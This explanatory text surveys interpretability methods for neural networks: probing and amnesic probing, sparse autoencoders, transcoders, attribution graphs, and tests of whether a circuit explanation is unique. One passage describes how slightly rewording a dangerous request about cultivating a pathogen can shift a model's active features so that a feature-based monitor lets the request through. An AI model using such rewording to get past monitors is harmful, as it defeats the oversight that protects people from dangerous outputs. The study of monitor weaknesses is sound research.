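This works only if the property is stored nowhere else. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two copies of the property y, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy and the researcher deletes it, leaving (0, y). If the rest of the network also uses the first copy, the output changes, but a new probe can still read y from the second. If it uses the second copy instead, the output stays the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that y doesn't matter. In Jiang's experiments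 on small networks, new probes recovered the original accuracy after such a deletion in nearly every case.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) repeated the deletion. It trained a probe on the language model BERT, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another on what remained, until no linear probe could do better than naming the most common label. It then measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

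Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. In the part-of-speech test, this left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the damage was specific to deleting the part-of-speech directions. The other control adds the correct labels back and retrains the network's final step to use them. If performance returns, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

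The first control is easy to fail. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. For grammatical relations between words, the original method made 779 deletions and reduced word-prediction accuracy to 8.7%, but 779 random deletions reduced it to 4.7%. The method also failed this control for detailed parts of speech. A gentler method, mean projection, deletes one direction per class, found by comparing the average activations of that class with those of all the others. Its 41 deletions for grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 79.5%, while 41 random deletions left it at 94.0%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses these relations.

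Removing a property more thoroughly can also overturn a finding that the network doesn't use it. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far. Deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by less than 5% on this task and a similar one. Repeated deletion removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. In most of these cases a new probe could still detect some of the property, so removing it completely might have lowered accuracy further.

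One trained network was an exception. After 23 deletions, a new probe did no better than chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may not have needed the information at that layer, or may have stored it in a form that linear probes can't read. Suppose a state records whether an applicant has a salary and whether they have savings, each as 0 or 1, and the property of interest is having exactly one of them. A linear probe would have to score (1, 0) and (0, 1) above zero and (0, 0) and (1, 1) below it. It can't, because the first two scores have the same sum as the last two, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A later layer could still easily compute the property.

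A probe's own weights are also an unreliable guide to what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it answered "True" or "False" under instructions to answer wrongly. They ranked the features found by a sparse autoencoder by how closely each matched a truth probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the distinction held but was less sharp. The deletions mostly changed "True" to "False" and did not make the answers more accurate.

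### From "can be decoded" to "is used"

The tests have a natural order for the auditor who suspects that the bank's model penalises poor areas, because a failed test makes the results of later ones hard to interpret.

1. Fit a linear probe and test it on postcodes it hasn't seen. Then see whether random labels, a network with random weights or a simple word count would do as well. If the probe fails, the model may still have the information at another layer or in a nonlinear form.

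2. Find applications in which a poor area and its usual companions, such as low income, don't occur together, and test the probe on them. A probe that passes supports the claim that information about the area is present at this layer. As Madsen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model uses it.

3. Remove the information and train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe succeeds, the removal has failed, and neither a change in the decisions nor the lack of one settles whether the model needs the information. The auditor must read and edit the activations at exactly the same point, which Jiang found easy to get wrong when comparing different kinds of network.

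4. Let the model finish from the edited activations, and compare its decisions with those after an equal number of random deletions. If only the targeted removal matters, the model probably depends on something in the deleted directions. If neither does, the model may have used the information at an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues suggest explaining the result for phrase boundaries.

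5. Supply the correct area labels again. If the old performance doesn't return, the removal probably took other information with it.

6. Change the information instead of removing it. The auditor edits the activations for an applicant from a poor area to resemble those for a well-off one. If the chance of refusal falls as predicted for new applicants, and the edit passes the validity test, the auditor has good evidence that the model uses the area in these decisions. How the later layers turn it into a refusal is a separate question, which no probe at a single layer can answer.

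## Reconstructing the computation

To find out how the bank's model gets from the fact that an applicant lives in a poor area to a refusal, researchers have to reconstruct the steps in between. They have done this almost completely for a few very small networks, but only in fragments for large ones.

### A network that adds in circles

One of the clearest successes is the explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised them, but after much more training it could do the rest as well, and the researchers investigated how it did this.

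They began with the weights that turn each number into a list of activations. They broke these lists down into waves, much as an audio engineer breaks a sound down into pure tones, and found that only a few frequencies mattered. For each frequency k, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. It can then add two numbers by adding their angles:

1. It converts a and b into cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).

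2. It multiplies these values and combines the products into the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, the formula is cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), adds up the results for all the frequencies, and picks the answer with the highest total.

For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Both are a whole number of turns around the circle, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. The network that the researchers studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, some of the possible answers to 100 + 50 score as follows:

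| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 45 would come almost level with the correct answer. The other frequencies separate them.

After finding the sines and cosines in the weights and activations, the researchers tested the proposed algorithm by removing parts of the output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse at addition, while removing everything except those five made it better. These results are expected if the network uses the proposed algorithm and unlikely if it had only memorised its answers.

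### Why large networks are harder

Nanda and colleagues had two big advantages. They could test every possible input, and they knew enough about the task to recognise a trigonometric formula. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, and for most of them nobody knows what algorithm to look for.

It's also unclear which parts to look at. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes a circuit as a set of features, linked by weights, that together perform a task. Ideally each feature would have its own neuron, or unit. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both French text and tennis, an analyst who sees it active in a circuit can't tell which one the circuit is using.

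### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a network can store more features than it has neurons because each feature is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and needs to represent three features: French, computer code and tennis. It can give each feature a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

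- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tennis: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

| Text contains | State | French reading | Code reading | Tennis reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
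| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can store all three features perfectly as long as the features appear one at a time. When two appear together, each reading falls to half its proper value. When all three appear, the neurons' state is the same as when none do. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most pages of text are about neither tennis nor code, so a language model could save a lot of space this way.

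In this example the first neuron responds to all three features, so looking at it alone would be confusing. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. There are as many neurons as features, and an analyst could separate the features completely by choosing different axes.

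### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, researchers have to find their directions without knowing in advance what the features are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first one through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. For a list of activations h, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the calculation in a form equivalent to this:

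f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature activations, φ is a function such as ReLU, and ĥ is the attempted copy of h. The autoencoder learns the weights W and the constants b. A typical training objective is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance between them. Training uses no labels for concepts such as French or tennis. If the activations are combinations of a limited number of patterns, the autoencoder should reach the lowest loss by learning those patterns. After training, researchers or another language model examine the texts that activate each feature and label it.

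Even an autoencoder that has found the right directions can rebuild a state inaccurately. Suppose it has learned exactly the three directions above and uses them both to read features and to rebuild the state. When a text contains French and code, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for both features are 0.5. The rebuilt state is then 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (0.25, 0.43). The remaining (0.25, 0.43) is the error term, the part of the original state that no feature accounts for.

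Such errors can be serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when one layer's state is replaced with a copy from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed right, although the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly.

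### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the state at one point in a network but not the calculation that leads to the next state. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The MLP contains the neurons that researchers find hard to interpret.

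A transcoder imitates the MLP. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output through sparse features:

W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

The formula looks like the autoencoder's, but the target is the result of a calculation instead of a copy of the input. Each feature has one set of weights that determines what activates it and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream, so researchers can trace how one feature influences the next.

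A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. It has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, according to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

### From features to a graph

An attribution graph maps how the features contributed to one particular output. The method, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025, has several steps.

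1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its activations.

2. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, then add the error at each point so that the totals match the original. Goodfire calls the result a local replacement model. A full replacement model leaves the errors out.

3. Hold the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the factors that keep activations to a standard size. The influence of each feature on later features is now just multiplication and addition.

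4. Calculate the strength of every connection. If a feature has an activation of 2, and the paths from it to a later feature have a combined weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input.

5. Remove the weak connections and, if it helps, group similar features together.

6. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In O’Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares this to the study of a mouse, in which researchers switch a part off and see whether the behaviour stops.

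The errors appear in the graph as separate nodes. An error node might contribute 0.4 to the score for "Austin", and the graph would show that amount but not what information it represents. Adding the errors makes the local model match the original on that prompt, but it doesn't explain what the transcoder missed. Goodfire's transcoder had a token accuracy of 59%, similar to what Anthropic had reported for its own, so a full replacement model, which leaves out the errors, would often continue a text differently from the original.

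Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular token. For example, it may show that information about Dallas passed from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token.

Goodfire tested the method on a task that Hanna and colleagues had studied in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a number above 11. The earlier study had found neurons that suppressed years before the starting year and promoted later ones. In Goodfire's graph, most of the influence ran from the last digits of "1711" to the point where the model predicts the next token, and many of the features did respond to larger numbers in a sequence.

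But the details differed from the earlier account. One influential feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and mainly promoted numbers between 10 and 30. The transcoder may have divided a general comparison into many narrow pieces. The choice of prompt may also explain the difference, since Goodfire selected its features using 1711 alone, while Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many prompts.

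### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses an attribution graph to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The graph shows two parallel paths.

On the first path, features that respond to the approximate sizes of the numbers activate others that represent a sum of roughly 92. On the second path, features respond to the last digits. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

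The researchers also found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in texts that didn't look like arithmetic, including a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This is good evidence that the feature is for adding and isn't tied to a particular way of writing a sum.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The description justifies the answer, because anyone can follow it and confirm that the result is 95, but it's wrong about how Claude computed it. Claude probably learned to add and to explain addition from different texts, so its explanation need not match its method.

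The graph is better evidence of the mechanism than Claude's description, but it also comes from an imitation. It leaves out whatever the error nodes contain and describes the calculation for only one prompt. It also does not show whether another circuit could account for the same behaviour equally well.

### Doubts about the features

An attribution graph can be only as good as its features, and these depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in the random numbers they started from. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. The other features may still be meaningful, since two autoencoders might divide the same subject into different but sensible categories. But an analyst can't assume that a feature is one of the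 network's own parts just because one autoencoder found it.

Labels are another weak point. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers who looked more closely at features with crisp labels often found that the features were much vaguer than their labels suggested. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

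In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data they had built from known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding most of the features that produced it.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some component, such as the feature directions, stayed random. The partly random versions did almost as well on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 for how easily people or models could interpret their features, while the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. When researchers used the features to edit a model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. As with the dead salmon, the result mostly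 counts against the tests. A trained autoencoder may still have found something real, but its scores are poor evidence that it has.

Simple methods other than linear probes can also beat autoencoders at practical tasks. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that autoencoders perform worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering their output.

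### One changed word

Ladner and Althoff worry about what happens when someone rephrases an input. In their example, an auditor reads a model's features to catch dangerous requests, and blocks a sentence about cultivating a pathogen because it activates features about growing microbes. After a slight change of wording, the leading features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the sentence through.

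To see how common this is, Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym from a standard database and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share no features.

| Model and type of replacement | Overlap in the worst layer | Average overlap |
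|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 |

An index of 0.27 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed on the list, so one synonym replaced more than half of them in the worst layer of GPT-2. An index of 0.78 means that about 17 or 18 stayed, so the problem varies a lot between models. Rephrasing the whole sentence changed the list more, and GPT-2's autoencoder kept only about 2 of the 20 features in its worst layer.

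Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Ladner and Althoff mention that the model changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the one-word tests. If the model's computation changes, a faithful description of it should change too. An auditor could still be misled, but by the model's fragility rather than by an inaccurate description.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the error directly. For a sentence and all its synonym variants, they looked for the largest difference δ between any activation in the original and the same activation in the copy. Testing examples can show only that δ is at least a certain size, so they adapted software that proves limits on a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. In GPT-2, both the differences they found and the limits they proved grew in later layers. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, as expected,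 because they have to imitate a calculation.

They then retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders on whole ranges of activations around each example instead of on the examples alone. This reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90%. The autoencoder also used 81% fewer features at a time, 13.9 on average. But Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 leading features under a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2's own sensitivity. Their proofs also cover only one layer at a time, since the software can't yet handle a whole language model.

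### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Many of these difficulties would disappear if researchers could use the original neurons, which leave no error term and don't depend on how a second network was trained. Researchers had mostly given up on this because neuron circuits seemed too large to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons measured the wrong thing.

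An MLP calculates its neurons' activations, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier studies had used the mixed values, but Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, whereas the mixed values have no such natural units.

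The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should assign a higher probability to "like" than to "likes". The researchers ranked neurons with RelP, which estimates each neuron's influence from a single backward pass through a simplified version of the calculation. They then kept the highest-ranking neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the right verb. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be at least as large to perform equally well.

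Arora and colleagues also studied the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons. The earlier experiment on Claude used a cross-layer transcoder. Finding similar steps in another model without using one makes it less likely that the steps in Claude were an artifact of the transcoder.

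Verb agreement is an easy case, however, and a circuit of 200 neurons isn't necessarily an explanation, because someone still has to work out what each neuron does. Arora and colleagues show that a circuit can be small without a replacement model, at least on these tasks, but they don't show that most neurons are easy to understand.

### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made that stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). He argues that most neurons track one main idea and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the ones that seem not to. Cammarata had helped establish the older view. In an image network called InceptionV1, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that first suggested superposition to them.

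One famous neuron in that network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. His explanation would predict this pattern. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

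Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that he and Olah found, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later layer reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

Cammarata also tested whether networks mix unrelated things in a single neuron when they run out of neurons. If they do, smaller networks should have neurons that are harder to interpret. He trained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes that varied by a factor of 300, and reports that the neurons stayed easy to interpret. The smaller networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the original network's last layer to its architecture. With a better architecture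 and the same training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

Cammarata thinks neurons in language models grow like branches, with each new response developing from an earlier one. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated. Activations in these models can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions as separate "poles" of a neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

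### Replies to Cammarata

The numbers drew a lot of attention because a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the essay valuable but warns that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This figure and the 1.7% are for the same model, but his tools and his standard for what counts as one meaning have changed.

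That standard is the main point of dispute. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on the cutoff he chooses. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job or several related ones depends on whether weak responses count.

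Weak responses matter for reconstructing a computation because many small contributions can add up. Even a correct label for each neuron's main function might miss information that the network stores in combinations of neurons. In the *Hindustan Times* article, Nanda raises a similar worry that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. Cammarata replies that understanding one neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so explanations should become easier to check as researchers understand more neurons.

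Other reactions differed more widely. *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the essay as a possible breakthrough but still considers interpretability very far from solved. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because recognising what most neurons respond to is much easier than knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

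Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and promises a technical paper with more detail. His case is strongest for InceptionV1, where he retrained the network and could compare versions. For language models, a good test would be to give someone only the written descriptions of a set of neurons and ask them to predict how active those neurons will be on new text, including when they are only weakly active. They would also predict how the output will change when researchers alter several of the neurons at once. Accurate predictions would greatly reduce the need for replacement models. If the descriptions predicted only the strongest activations, the missing information would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in the overlapping patterns that sparse autoencoders were meant to find.

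## Checking whether the reconstruction is the only one

More than one explanation can pass all the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues searched small networks and found that the usual tests of a mechanism almost never narrowed the candidates to one explanation.

### Two ways to compute XOR

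Suppose a bank's network sends an application to a clerk if the applicant has a salary or savings but not both. Let a be 1 if there is a salary and b be 1 if there are savings. The network then has to compute the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two possible algorithms are:

- Either but not both: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- One alone: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

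The either-but-not-both and one-alone algorithms give the same output on all four possible inputs, so you can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses. But their intermediate steps differ. Either-but-not-both computes "a OR b" and "a AND b", while one-alone computes "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a".

Consider a network with three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

u₁ = ReLU(a − b), u₂ = ReLU(b − a), u₃ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

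v₁ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃, v₂ = u₃

output = v₁ − v₂

An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Input (a, b) | u₁, u₂, u₃ | v₁, v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

### Swapping intermediate values

An interchange intervention tests whether a unit plays the role of a particular step in an algorithm. To test whether v₂ plays the role of "a AND b" in either-but-not-both:

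1. Choose a base input and a source input, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1).

2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give "a AND b" the value it has for the source. "a OR b" is 1 as before, "a AND b" changes from 0 to 1, and the answer becomes 0.

3. Do the same to the network. Keep v₁ = 1 from the base and take v₂ = 1 from the source. The output is 1 − 1 = 0.

4. Record whether the two answers match. Here they do.

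5. Repeat this for every pair of inputs. Four inputs give 16 pairs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that match. It is 16 out of 16 both for v₂ as "a AND b" and for v₁ as "a OR b". We might conclude that the network uses either-but-not-both.

However, one-alone also gets a perfect score in the same network, using the first layer. With u₁ as "a AND NOT b" and u₂ as "b AND NOT a", every swap again gives the right answer, because u₃'s contributions through v₁ and v₂ cancel and the output is always u₁ + u₂.

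Scores below 100% can also be misleading. Treating u₃ as "a OR b" gives 69% accuracy, even though changing u₃ in the first layer never affects the output. The score is this high because the algorithm's answer isn't supposed to change in 11 of the 16 pairs.

These tests come from a theory called causal abstraction. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, it requires a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The two have to satisfy

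τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on the network N. On the left we intervene in the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right we make the corresponding change in the algorithm A and run that. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm gives correct answers about what the network would do under those interventions. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this agreement alone doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

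### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read every unit in each of these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

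They also worked in the other direction, choosing two candidate algorithms and searching for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. For another XOR network, the researchers report testing 56 formulas, four of which had perfect mappings. In one, a unit computes "a AND b", while in another the same unit computes "NOT (a AND b)" and a later step compensates. All four are variations on either-but-not-both, and none uses "a AND NOT b". They do differ on location, since either of two units could serve as "a OR b". In this case the test narrowed down the type of algorithm more than the location of each step.

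Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three units and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected networks that computed more gates to use their units more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity for alternative explanations.

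One counterexample in a toy network is enough to show that a set of tests does not guarantee a unique explanation, but toy networks can't show how many explanations a language model has. A language model has far more spare components than an XOR network, which could allow more explanations, but it performs far more tasks, which could rule some out. It also has many more possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail.

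Méloux and colleagues took a step towards realistic data by training a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked when given the earlier layers' values. Each of these could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers.

### Rivals in language models

Researchers can't test every part of a language model, but they can test every combination within a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire. In that demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. This shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no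 other group would have the same effect.

Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models and selected 12 neurons for each question. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tried them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

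In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. It makes sense, though, because a smaller push can change an uncertain answer, and more groups of neurons can supply a small push.

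Different circuits don't always give different explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model continues a sequence of tokens it has seen earlier in the text. They used groups of tokens that were rare or common in the training data, ran a standard automatic search several times for each group, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Parts found with one group of tokens also worked on the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

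Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the text after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests detected this difference, which makes it more likely that the 75 circuits were variations on one mechanism, at least at the level of whole components.

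That conclusion doesn't extend to all circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, not assume that they do or don't.

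### When the score favours the worse circuit

One might hope to choose between rival circuits by their faithfulness scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. To calculate it, researchers keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the model and see how closely the outputs match the original's. The main score in the study was

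F(S) = −E[D_KL(p_M ‖ p_S)]

where p_M and p_S are the output probabilities of the full model and of the circuit S. D_KL measures how far apart they are, and E is the average over prompts. A score of zero is perfect, and lower scores are worse.

Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found for four language tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, usually by counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit that reproduced the behaviour worse got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

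Most of these mistakes were small, with the wrongly preferred circuit only about one to two percentage points worse on average. But replacing signals with zeros could lead to much larger mistakes. In a separate experiment on completing a range of years, Geng and colleagues compared circuits they had made by editing a published one. Using zeros led to the wrong choice in 53.4% of pairs, and the chosen circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

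Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement signals caused the problem, because these signals change the inputs to the parts that remain. They chose 100 pairs that the score kept ranking wrongly on new prompts and restored some of the full model's own signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing connections was enough.

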